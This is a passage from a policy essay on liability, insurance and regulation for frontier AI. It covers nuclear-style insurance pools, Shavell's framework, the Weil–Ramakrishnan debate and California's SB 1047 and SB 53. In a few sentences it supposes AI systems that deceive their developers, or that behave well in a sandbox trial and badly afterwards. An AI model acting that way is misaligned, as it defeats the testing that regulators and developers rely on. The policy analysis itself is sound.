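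His most striking evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report of 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. For 95 reactors, the insurers' estimate means an accident about every four years, and the government's means one about every 210 years. In 1992, a study of the actual accident record found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

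This shows the insurers were less complacent than the government, but they may not have understood reactors any better. Insurers tend to charge extra when they are uncertain, as Trout noted in 2024, so their high premiums may have reflected caution more than knowledge. They also had a limited amount at stake. Adjusted for inflation, the most the nuclear pool will pay has not risen substantially since 1957.

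Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought about. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or sharply raised their prices. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout therefore wants AI insurers to work through disaster scenarios in advance.

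He also thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If it applied to many companies, set minimum cover at only about $100 million and allowed exclusions, insurers would leave out catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves. He would apply a requirement only to frontier developers and to specified catastrophes, with policies of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. The law would bar developers from using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so provide no independent check.

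Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that few would offer more than about $500 million of such cover, and that annual premiums would be around 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for the same amount at a single-reactor nuclear site.

He would prefer the developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. Each member would pay according to its risk and have a reason to stop the others from being reckless. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, which would help with the shortage of expertise that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. If the developers refused to cooperate, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint pool, probably at higher prices. Either way, a $2 billion policy would not cover even the hospital cyberattack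 that kills 300 people, which comes to $3 billion at $10 million per life, so the main benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and safety conditions.

### What developers could buy in 2026

In 2026, many insurers prepared to cover less AI risk. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January. More than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions, and *The Information* reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's version applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in a complaint.

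In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and policies for professional errors, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to do so. The change matters less for catastrophes than for everyday lawsuits, because Trout had already found that standard policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

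Specialist insurers have started to offer policies written for AI, but the coverage limits are small. CSIS reports that Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. The policies mostly serve businesses that use or sell AI products, and typically cover problems such as false output or poor performance.

The largest developers can buy more cover, but still very little compared with the losses from a catastrophe. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, enough to pay for 30 deaths at $10 million each. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company also warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market.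 Both companies have reportedly considered self-insurance.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the insurance industry could not afford a single mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published by AI Frontiers, sets out how investors might supply some of the money insurers lack through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined disaster occurred, the payout would come from the investors' money.

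By contrast, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies were already paying some claims and a separate market would develop, as it had for cyber risks. The small policies now on sale support their view for ordinary claims, but are little evidence that private insurers will cover a catastrophe.

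In July 2026, a report by 37 authors from AIUC, several insurance companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere outlined an AI version of Price-Anderson. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the federal government would back both. CSIS supports preparing such a system but warns that the nuclear model does not fit AI neatly. A reactor accident happens at one known site, while a defect in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

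Congress would therefore have to define a qualifying AI disaster precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

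## The case against relying on lawsuits after the harm

Even with compulsory insurance, a lawsuit starts only after someone gets hurt. A government can act before the harm by setting safety rules, requiring tests or refusing a license. Some critics of AI liability think frontier AI needs this kind of regulation more than lawsuits. Others fear that liability would suppress useful technology.

### Shavell's four conditions

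In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four conditions that help determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when companies know more about a danger than the government does, because it lets them choose the precautions. Frontier developers employ many of the leading experts and see how a new model behaves before anyone else. But they do not yet understand the most serious risks well, and fear of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate. A regulator could require them to test for these risks and share the results.

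Regulation has the advantage when an injurer is judgment-proof, because such a company still has to obey a safety rule or lose its license.

Regulation also works better than lawsuits when injurers are likely to escape being sued. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, and the victim never learns that AI was involved. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposed a fund, paid for partly or wholly by industry, to compensate victims when a lawsuit would probably fail, for instance because the harm was legally unforeseeable. This would help victims, but it would give a developer little reason to be careful if its rivals shared the cost.

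Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation, since courts spend nothing on activities that harm nobody, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike. That saving is large for an activity like driving, which involves millions of people, but it is small for frontier models because only a handful of companies train them.

For catastrophes, then, regulation is favored because companies may be unable to pay or may escape lawsuits. Cost matters little, and knowledge favors regulation in some ways and liability in others. But governments can use both. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell assumed that regulators know too little about each company's risk and that companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Under these assumptions, neither tool works properly alone, and using both is generally better.

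Suppose a regulator oversees two developers and cannot tell which is riskier. Basic care costs $10 million and full care costs $40 million. The safer developer's expected harm is $40 million with no care, $20 million with basic care and $10 million with full care. The riskier developer's expected harm is ten times as high at each level of care. Under strict liability, each developer expects to pay for only 40% of the harm it causes.

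| Policy | Safer developer's choice | Riskier developer's choice | Total cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits alone | No care | Full care | $180 million |
| Rule requiring basic care | Basic care | Basic care | $240 million |
| Rule requiring full care | Full care | Full care | $190 million |
| Rule requiring basic care, plus lawsuits | Basic care | Full care | **$170 million** |

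The combination works best because the rule stops the safer developer from doing nothing, while the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier one to do more than the rule requires. But if developers expected to pay only 1% of the harm, as they might for a catastrophe, lawsuits would add nothing to the rule. The regulator would then do better to require full care from both. Weil's proposed punitive damages are meant to raise that percentage.

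### Gap-filler or centerpiece

The best-known debate about liability and regulation for frontier AI took place in 2024 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. In May, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should fill the gap until regulation is in place and support that regulation afterwards.

Critics of relying on lawsuits still see strengths in tort law. Courts can judge a new practice when a case arises, without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may also find it harder to sway courts in many states than to influence one agency. And the prospect of damages gives companies another reason to obey safety rules, and sometimes to exceed them.

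Their doubts go beyond the problem of paying for very large harms. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Juries may lack the expertise to judge a developer's precautions, and many of the experts who could advise them have close ties to the companies. The effect of liability also depends on a company's own view of the risk, so the most overconfident developer may push ahead fastest. If governments had to choose between liability and regulation, the three authors would probably favor regulation.

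Weil replied in August that regulators do not know what to require. They can make every company adopt a well-established precaution, but he thinks no set of rules could ensure the safety of very capable AI systems, short of a global ban on models above a certain level of capability. A company that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to look for better precautions. He also rejects nuclear power as a model for AI because, he argues, regulators do know how to make reactors safe, though their rules have almost entirely stifled the industry's growth.

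Weil relies on compulsory insurance and on legislation that sets the liability rules in advance to deal with slow courts and overconfident developers. The insurance requirement brings the two sides closer together. Weil acknowledges that a law is partly ex ante regulation if it stops a developer from deploying a model until it finds an insurer or enough capital. His opponents suggest that legislatures consider compulsory insurance, as well as damages above compensation for especially risky conduct.

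Weil also lists problems that liability cannot solve. A developer may be unable to stop a foreign government's hackers from stealing its model, no matter how much it would owe in damages, so he would consider security rules and direct government help. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he adds that developers might move to countries with weaker laws. Victims could still sue, but might collect nothing from a developer with few assets in their country. A treaty could require countries to enforce each other's judgments, though Weil doubts this is feasible. Liability would also do little to restrain governments that use AI or take over AI companies, because officials respond more to political pressure than to damages.

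Ramakrishnan's position has moved back and forth. In September 2024, four months after the Lawfare article, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and he recommended building on tort law instead. By 2026, he believed that such capabilities were emerging and called ex ante regulation urgent.

Ramakrishnan also considers ways for legislatures to strengthen tort law. A developer that harmed someone might owe extra damages if it had not looked for such harms or hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, executives might be personally liable if their company had skipped a safeguard that a comparable rival used. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but he doubts they would fully offset the incentive to avoid finding evidence of danger.

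### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

The punitive damages Weil proposes would require a jury to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not occur. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk requires such an estimate, since a regulator has to know roughly how large a risk is to decide how strict a rule should be. The regulator also has to decide earlier, without an actual failure to learn from.

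Weil is right that regulators must also estimate the chance of disaster, but their estimate can often be much rougher. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguard is worth requiring if the chance without it is above 0.01%. A regulator who believes the chance is between 0.02% and 1% can therefore require it. A jury with the same range of estimates would have to choose an award between $200 million and $10 billion.

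This advantage depends on knowing that the safeguard works. Weil has good reason to doubt that regulators know what to require for systems that might deceive their developers. Regulators have more information to work with on misuse, since developers already monitor accounts and test models for dangerous abilities.

A jury also sees only the systems that have harmed someone, whereas a regulator can require tests of every frontier model, including those that would never produce a near miss.

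### The cost to innovation

A liability rule can stop a developer from releasing a model that would do more good than harm. Suppose a model would bring $300 million in benefits, of which the developer would collect $100 million, and cause $150 million in expected harm. Society would gain $150 million from its release, but a strictly liable developer would lose $50 million and so would not release it.

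Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits probably drove some valuable vaccines off the market or reduced their supply, and he cites research crediting a federal liability shield with reviving the industry. He also expects liability to influence which customers AI companies serve. Some chatbot users have mental health problems, so a developer may prefer to sell to businesses even if consumers would be equally profitable.

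Weil proposes subsidies for useful AI, and also argues that many developers could make their models safer without giving up much of the benefit. If so, liability would mostly lead them to add safeguards, and sometimes to delay a release.

Weil also claims that regulation would hinder innovation at least as much as liability for the same reduction in risk, because agencies would make some rules too strict and others too lax. This is plausible for detailed technical rules, but he gives no measurements to support the comparison. A requirement to test models and report the results might cost little and still reveal a serious danger.

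The innovation argument is strongest for everyday uses such as medical advice, where many people benefit and each mistake does limited harm. It is weaker for catastrophic risks. If the model in the example also carried the $2 billion of expected harm from Weil's clinical trial, it would not be worthwhile even if its developer collected all $300 million of the benefits.

Cybersecurity is a harder case because the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. If hacking tools become widespread, releasing one more model openly might help defenders more than criminals. Strict liability would make the developer pay for attacks carried out with its model without crediting it for attacks that others used the model to prevent.

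### Paying twice for insurance

Tort scholar Mark Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. He criticizes the common view that AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect, so commercial distributors should pay for all the harm it causes. According to the abstract posted by law professor Christopher Robinette, this view ignores the cost of duplicated insurance.

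Suppose an AI product has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury with $50,000 in hospital bills. Buyers already pay a health insurer to cover those bills. If the maker is strictly liable, it will buy liability insurance for the same bills and raise its price by at least $50 to pay for it. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability may make products safer, but argues that buyers still lose if the extra safety is worth less to them than the extra insurance costs.

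The argument is much weaker when an AI catastrophe kills non-users. The patients in the hospital cyberattack did not buy the model, so they did not pay a higher price for it. They might pay indirectly if most businesses used AI and passed on the cost, but what they paid would be only weakly connected to how much they benefited from the insurance. Health insurance pays for treatment but does not replace a dead parent's income. In a large enough disaster, the victims' own insurers might run out of money, so there would be less duplication.

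Punitive damages for a near miss raise a different issue, because they are based on a disaster that did not happen and that no health insurer has paid for. Geistfeld's objection therefore applies mainly to broad strict liability for ordinary injuries to customers, and less to a narrow rule for catastrophic risks.

### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball, a skeptic of AI regulation, worries that tort liability could end a long period of rapid innovation in software. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he observes that new technologies often flourish where the law limits liability, as it does for COVID vaccines and rocket launches. This pattern suggests that limiting liability helps new technologies, but governments may grant such protection to technologies they already want to promote.

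Ball doubts that AI companies can avoid lawsuits indefinitely, since courts could extend liability without a new statute. He considers two compromises. In one, companies would accept a central regulator in return for protection from lawsuits or firm limits on liability. In the other, they would earn protection by following the industry's best practices. He also sketches a more unusual system in which AI agents negotiate a contract for each commercial use. A florist automating routine work might get generous promises of compensation from the AI company, while a hospital would have to accept more of the risk. AI companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims.

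A reader replied that the main question in AI liability is what a negligent developer owes an injured stranger who has no contract with it. Ball's system partly addresses this, because the contracts could include compensation for bystanders and lawmakers could set minimum terms. But bystanders don't take part in the negotiation, and both parties to the contract would save money by keeping that compensation low. Without strong minimum terms, victims could lose their right to sue under the shield and get little in return.

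Ball says his system probably would not cover catastrophic risks, such as a drug company accidentally causing a pandemic while doing research with AI. He believes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks. He suggests addressing these risks with collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or with technical standards aimed at catastrophes.

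*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) later developed another version of the exchange. Government-authorized private bodies would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. The families in the hospital case probably could not sue a certified developer, and their safety would depend on how well the private body had checked the developer's work.

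Ball and Ramakrishnan later agreed, in a July 2025 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that improving public understanding of the risks is one of the main tasks of frontier AI regulation, and arguably the most important for now.

### When companies and society disagree about the risk

In 2025, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he argued that inconsistent state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He also thought it was too early to rely on tort law, because norms about AI were still forming and judges lacked technical expertise.

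Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty. To pass a safety rule, a legislature has to agree that the danger justifies the cost. A liability rule requires less agreement, because the amount developers pay depends on the harm they cause. If AI turns out to be safe, they will owe little.

He also argues that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state requirements because it does not tell companies which tests to run or which documents to file. This addresses concerns about paperwork better than those about cost. States could still adopt different liability standards or limits on damages. A developer that sells one model nationwide would respond to the average of those rules, so strict liability in a few states would have only part of its intended effect.

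The larger difficulty is that liability's deterrent effect depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose releasing a model is worth $200 million to a developer that could pay for a $100 billion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the developer should hold the model back. But a developer that believes the chance is 0.1% expects to pay only $100 million, and will release it.

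In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modeled algorithms whose potential harm to others was highly uncertain. They found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. When tests were cheap, combining compulsory testing with developer liability came close to the best possible result, even if developers could not pay for all the harm.

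In a later version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues put more emphasis on how hard it is to charge for harm when developers have limited liability or different beliefs from the rest of society. They instead examined combining testing with regulatory approval, which would reduce the risks and preserve many of AI's benefits but would not guarantee an efficient result.

By May 2026, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) had gone further, concluding that Pigouvian taxes fall short of the best result because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes. These taxes charge a company for the harm it does to others, much as strict liability does after an accident. In the example above, a charge ten times the actual harm would correct for the developer's optimism, but it would wrongly deter a developer with an accurate view of the risk.

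Under their solution, the regulator first decides whether to allow an algorithm's immediate release or require a trial in a "sandbox," a controlled setting. If it requires a trial, it then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. In the model, this achieves the best result for society.

These results count against Weil's claim that disagreement favors liability, at least when companies are too optimistic. Compulsory insurance would help because the insurer's estimate would set the price the developer pays in advance. A sandbox trial, however, is useful only if it reveals the danger. An AI system that behaved well during the trial and badly afterwards could mislead the regulator as well as its developer.

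### Customers and rivals

The effect of liability also depends on how companies do business with one another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a formal model published in October, examines a provider that sells other businesses access to an AI model. Making the provider liable for accidents directly encourages it to spend on safety, because preventing an accident then saves it money. But liability also raises costs, which can reduce sales and so lower the return on making the product safer.

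Suppose a safety improvement saves $10 in accident costs per sale, and the provider's liability raises the saving to $15. Without that liability, the improvement is worth $10,000 at 1,000 sales. If higher prices then reduce sales to 800, it is worth $12,000, and the companies have more reason to pay for it. If sales fall to 600, it is worth only $9,000, and they have less reason. In the model, whether the incentive rises or falls depends on the nature of the accident costs.

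In one of the model's cases, the provider passes its liability to customers through higher fees, and neither investment in safety nor anyone's profit changes. Because the model treats accident costs as an expense that grows with sales, it fits frequent, insurable accidents better than a single disaster that bankrupts the provider.

Liability is unlikely to deter a developer from accelerating a race, even if each developer pays for the harm its own systems cause. Weil imagines that Meta releases a powerful model openly and Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up. OpenAI, under pressure to move faster, then releases a dangerous system. A court could hold OpenAI liable but would not plausibly make Meta pay for accelerating the race. Weil suggests that direct regulation of open releases may be necessary, along with international agreements and antitrust exemptions that let companies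 slow down together.

Liability also gives companies little reward for safety research that their rivals can copy, so Weil would support such research with prizes, grants and other public funding.

Liability may even make a race worse if a developer is close to bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has caused great harm but has not yet lost the lawsuit. If it expects the judgment to take everything it has, it may take on a risky project that could earn enough to save it.

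Suppose a developer has $10 billion and expects to owe $15 billion. It could rush out a new model with a 20% chance of earning $20 billion and an 80% chance of losing the $10 billion. On average, the gamble loses $4 billion, not counting any harm the new model might do to others. But the owners have a reason to take it, because they will be left with nothing if they wait and with $15 billion after paying the judgment if the model succeeds.

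Ramakrishnan thinks negligence creates less of this incentive than strict liability, because the developer might win the first case and further reckless behavior might turn the jury against it. A regulator with the power to block an unsafe release could stop the gamble while the lawsuit was pending.

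## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophes and allowed the state to sue those that did not. The frontier AI laws that California and New York have since adopted rely mostly on disclosure and carry much smaller penalties.

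Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. In California, an outside group that promotes a bill is called its sponsor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The Action Fund is a documented link between the bill and Open Philanthropy's network, although Open Philanthropy's grants went to the Action Fund's sister organization, the Center for AI Safety. The analysis also calls the Center a co-sponsor, which blurs the distinction between the two.

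### From ruling out danger to reasonable care

The early versions required a developer to predict what its model would be able to do. Before training, it had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability," an ability that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
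- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that could not rule these out had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and follow a written safety protocol. It also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster.

To hold a developer liable for a disaster, the state would have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules. A developer that wrongly concluded its model was harmless would still have complied with the bill if it had acted in good faith, reported the error within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

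The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model before training it. The Senate committee replied that a developer unable to rule out the danger could still train the model with safeguards. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption for supposedly harmless models anyway. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee argued that it made little sense to assume very large models were risky and then exempt some of them completely.

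The Assembly committee also rewrote the list of disasters and renamed them "critical harms." Cyberattacks and autonomous crimes would now count if they caused mass casualties, whatever the financial damage. The committee narrowed an exception to cover only harm from information that was already public. It warned that under the old wording, the bill might not have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have picked up a knife.

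In August, Wiener replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take reasonable care. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* defines this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, which is the ordinary standard in negligence cases. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks.

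The April 16 version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), already contains much the same factors, as guidance for a new state agency that would draft model jury instructions. In the March version, those instructions were for lawsuits by people injured by a dangerous model, so the drafters probably expected such people to sue under existing law.

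The table compares the April version with the late-August text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI legislation.

| Term | April 16 | Late August |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as such a model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, plus some expensive modified versions |
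| Safety standard | Reasonable assurance that the protocol would prevent critical harm | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm |
| Who could enforce the safety rules | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development costs excluding labor, then 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% |
| When penalties applied | After any violation | After a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
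| Punitive damages | Allowed, with no stated test | Allowed under California's general punitive damages statute |

### What a victim could have done

SB 1047 did not give victims a right to sue for violations of its safety rules. In the hypothetical hospital cyberattack that kills 300 people, the Attorney General could have sued the developer, and the developer's failure to monitor accounts when most rivals did would have been evidence against it. The victims' families would have had to bring their own negligence claims, which the bill preserved. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent.

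The bill would also have made evidence easier to find. It would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and outside audit reports, with some redactions, to keep detailed test records for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to take reasonable care to make harms traceable to their models. Traceability might have helped families who could not tell which model a criminal had used.

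### Penalties and punitive damages

The maximum penalty depended on the model's training cost. Under the August text, a developer that spent $100 million on computing power to train a model faced at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. If a first violation caused $500 million of damage, the maximum penalty would equal 2% of the harm. Compensation mattered more because the Attorney General could also seek damages, potentially for the full $500 million.

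Two provisions would have made it harder for a company to avoid paying. A court could have held related companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to limit liability unreasonably and this would frustrate recovery. A developer could not have relied on putting a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets to escape liability. The August text also voided contracts that shifted liability for violations onto customers. Neither provision would have helped if the whole corporate group could not pay.

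The March version of SB 1047 did not mention punitive damages. Weil writes that the Senate Judiciary Committee added them. They appear in the April 16 text without an explanation of when a court should award them or in what amount. By late August, the clause referred to a section of California's Civil Code that requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice.

The reference to the Civil Code would have made the clause much weaker than Weil's proposal. In his clinical-trial example, he would charge the company $2 billion for the risk of a catastrophe even though it believes its system is safe. Under the Civil Code, that company would probably owe no punitive damages. Punitive damages would be easier to win against a developer that released a model after its own tests showed serious danger, because malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

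The August changes also affected when the state could act. The late-August text let the state seek a court order after any violation, whereas the April version had required harm or an imminent threat. It also allowed lawsuits for damages and financial penalties, though the penalties no longer applied to violations that had caused no harm or imminent threat. These terms do not match Consumer Watchdog's report that amendments recommended by Anthropic had loosened the bill's liability terms so that the Attorney General could seek only a court order, and only after a catastrophe.

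### Weil's verdict

*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), published in May 2024 before the Assembly amended the bill, called it an important first step and its safety rules reasonable. Weil thought the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development, but that the danger of openly releasing very capable models justified this.

His main objection was that a developer would be liable only if the state could prove a violation. Proving that a safety plan had been inadequate would be very hard if nobody had yet thought of a better one, so he wanted the bill to make developers strictly liable.

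Weil also used the bill's definitions to support his reading of existing tort law. He argued that if a model could plausibly cause more than $500 million of damage and nobody knew how to make it safe, it was hard to deny that building it was abnormally dangerous. But a plausible disaster can still be very unlikely, and the bill identified covered models by computing power, without requiring proof that they were dangerous. A court could therefore accept the need for precautions and still reject strict liability.

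He welcomed the punitive damages clause because it could punish a company before a catastrophe occurred, but he criticized it for lacking a method for setting the amount. He also objected to basing the civil penalties on training costs instead of risk. Two models that cost the same to train would carry the same maximum penalty even if one was ten times as dangerous.

Finally, Weil wanted the bill to include his insurance requirement. Wiener's August amendments added neither that nor strict liability.

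### No sign of the liability scholarship

Neither committee analysis cites Weil, Shavell or any other scholar of tort liability. The Senate committee relied on sources such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on AI risk, open letters about extinction, and a report from the Center for a New American Security. It discussed existing tort law only by noting California's general duty of ordinary care and remarking that reasonableness is a common standard.

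The passages that the Senate analysis quotes from the sponsors' letters do not cite the scholarship either. The Center for AI Safety wrote about dangerous capabilities, Encode Justice about testing and security, and Economic Security California Action about the market power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An August 2024 guide, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, explains that developers already have to take reasonable care under tort law, but does not refer to any research. The Senate analysis lists 41 organizations as sponsors or supporters. LawAI is not among them, but the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which later funded Trout's research on insurance, is. No known testimony from the hearings cites the research, though a witness may have raised it there or in private.

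The timing allows for some influence. Weil released his main paper in January 2024, a few weeks before Wiener introduced the bill, and the punitive damages clause came in April. But legislatures often include punitive damages in laws that have nothing to do with AI, and Weil praises the clause in his commentary without suggesting he had any part in it.

### Open models, misuse and startups

CalChamber (2024) objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block any conceivable misuse of their models by others. It later told the Assembly that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Wiener's August amendments partly addressed this by requiring reasonable care and covering only harm that a model had caused or "materially enabled." The section-by-section guide explains that judges would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm without the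 model. If only the criminal had to pay, most victims of a large attack would go uncompensated.

CalChamber feared that developers would have to build a shutdown switch into open models, which anyone could download. The Assembly committee limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. But a developer that released a model's weights still had to take care that modified copies would not cause a disaster.

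The committee itself doubted that developers could meet this responsibility. Its version of the bill left the original developer responsible until someone had retrained the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power that made a new model subject to the bill. Yet OpenAI had said that as few as 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behavior. The committee put that at about 200,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), or one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion reportedly used in GPT-4's original training. The 13 trillion figure came from a leak and may be wrong, but even a substantial error would leave a very large gap.

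The reasonable care standard eased the problem, since a developer would not have had to guarantee that every modified copy was safe. But the developer might still have had to keep a dangerous model's weights private if no safeguard could survive retraining. Weil considered this a benefit, though whether it was a flaw depends on how dangerous such models are.

Opponents also warned about the effect on smaller companies. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill favored existing large models and products built on them over new competitors. Wiener replied that it covered only a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. By August, a startup that spent less than $10 million retraining someone else's model had no duties under the bill. It could still have suffered indirectly if large developers had stopped releasing the open models it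 used.

Chamber of Progress also described the feared disasters as having "no basis in reality." The Senate committee contrasted this with warnings from industry leaders, and quoted support for the bill from the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener said at an Assembly hearing in June that developers would not need the government's permission to release a model. They would have to decide for themselves whether the remaining risk was reasonable, knowing the state might sue if they were wrong.

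### The votes and the veto

The bill met little opposition at first. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records a 9–0 vote in the Senate Judiciary Committee in April and a 32–1 vote in the full Senate on May 21. Support had weakened by the end of the summer. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, according to FastDemocracy, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his veto message, he argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so strict standards would apply to even a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that California should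 not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI systems were being used.

Newsom's reasons for the veto resemble CalChamber's complaints that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses, and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. He did not single out the damages or penalties for criticism in his veto message. He was right that the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum training cost. However, the law he signed a year later also identified frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so that part of his objection was evidently not decisive.

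### SB 53 and the missing liability

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert working group to develop a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

Weil and Arnold objected to the group's draft report that insurance depends on liability, since an insurer pays only what its customer owes. Suppose an AI system causes an average of $10 million of harm a year, but courts make the developer pay for only a tenth of it. An insurer would base the premium on an expected payout of $1 million a year and would gain nothing from preventing the other $9 million of harm. Even if a law required the developer to buy insurance, the public would still bear nine-tenths of the cost.

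SB 53, Wiener's next bill on frontier AI, became law in September 2025 without creating new liability for catastrophic harm or requiring insurance. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

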